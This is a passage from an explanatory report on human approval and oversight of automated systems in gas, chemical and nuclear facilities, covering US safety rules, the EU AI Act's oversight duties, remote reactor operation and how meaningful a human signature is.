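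The approval has to come before the action, so the senior operator must judge, perhaps within minutes, that nothing in the approved procedures will work. Retrieval software could help by searching for a permitted alternative that she has overlooked. If it finds none, it may still have missed one.

### The commander at a chemical leak

At an LPG or LNG site in the United States, the corresponding duties come from 29 CFR 1910.120(q), a workplace safety rule on hazardous-substance emergencies. The senior official responding takes charge of the incident command system. That official must identify the hazards as far as possible, choose suitable operations and protective equipment, and limit the danger area to people actively working there. Those people must work in groups of at least two, with backup crews standing by.

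The commander must also appoint a safety officer who knows the operations under way. If conditions become immediately dangerous, the safety officer can change, suspend or stop the work and must then inform the commander. One person can therefore stop a plan that another made. Software could alert the safety officer to danger, but it would be a poor substitute for the officer if it relied on the same sensors and forecasts as the plan.

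### The European oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A machine-learning system that detects a dangerous pressure and closes a gas valve would probably qualify. Software that only finds a page in a manual might not, because the Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

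Article 14 of the Act will then require developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output, and stop it in a safe state. The company using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

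The Act does not generally require a human in the loop. A supervisor with a stop button may satisfy the Act, but would have little control over a valve that can do harm in 20 seconds. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act normally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for opening a gas valve. A two-person check would be too slow for emergency isolation but could suit a slow, irreversible action such as venting a store.

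### Remotely and autonomously operated reactors

US rules now allow for reactors that can survive accidents without operators' help, but they still require licensed people. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, part of the new Part 53 rules, distinguishes plants that depend on human action to limit an accident from "self-reliant" plants. At both kinds, only people with the appropriate licence may work the controls. A licensed person must also approve any emergency departure from the plant's licence, as at older reactors.

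The NRC's rules give automation more freedom in normal operation. A reactor may raise and lower its power to match electricity demand, which is called load following, if an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse an unsafe change. Any one of the three is enough, so a person need not check each change. Machines may therefore act alone within limits that engineers have analysed, but a person must approve going beyond the licence.

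The section specifies who may operate the reactor but not where that person must be. Each plant must follow an NRC-approved staffing plan. For conventional light-water reactors, the NRC accepts, in guidance from September 2025, an industry method for letting some emergency staff respond remotely. This allows advisers to start work before they reach the plant, but the guidance does not authorise anyone to run the reactor from home.

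A remote control room also depends on its communication link. A link that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. That may be acceptable for a reactor that can cool itself for three days, but not for one that needs a valve opened within 30 minutes. An earthquake that damages the reactor can also cut the link.

In Britain, operators have to reduce risks until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. Mascherona and colleagues apply this principle to AI control of small reactors and rule out full autonomy from the start. They list ways a handover can go wrong, including a machine that requests help too late, a person who takes control without understanding the state of the plant, and a machine that fails to take over when its operator is incapacitated. Rules that reserve the controls for people need an exception for when the operator is incapacitated.

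### What a signature achieves

Requiring a named person to approve an action makes it easier to find someone to blame afterwards. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people with limited control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where a misleading light and misguided training led to the operators' mistake.

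Personal responsibility can still improve decisions in advance. A shift manager who will have to answer for an evacuation has a reason to demand a second instrument, practise with the software and refuse to use it if it performs badly. Naming the decision-maker also reduces the kind of confusion that led Yoshida to pretend he had stopped the seawater injection. These benefits depend on the shift manager having some power over equipment and staffing. If managers above her bought the software and cut her crew, they should share the responsibility.

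Approval amounts to control only if the person has time to think, evidence that does not come from the software, and real freedom to refuse. Plants can test this in a simulator by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones. If shift managers reject 18 out of 20 wrong recommendations, their approval is a useful safeguard, but if they reject only two, the software is in effect making the decisions. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate, since two rejections are compatible with a true rejection rate of about 1 to 32 percent, but even 32 percent would be poor.

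CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the software's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of human users. Investigators could then compare what the software proposed with what the manager approved and see how long she had to consider it. If she approved an evacuation recommendation four seconds after it appeared, investigators would question her conduct, but they should also ask who designed a job that gave her so little time.
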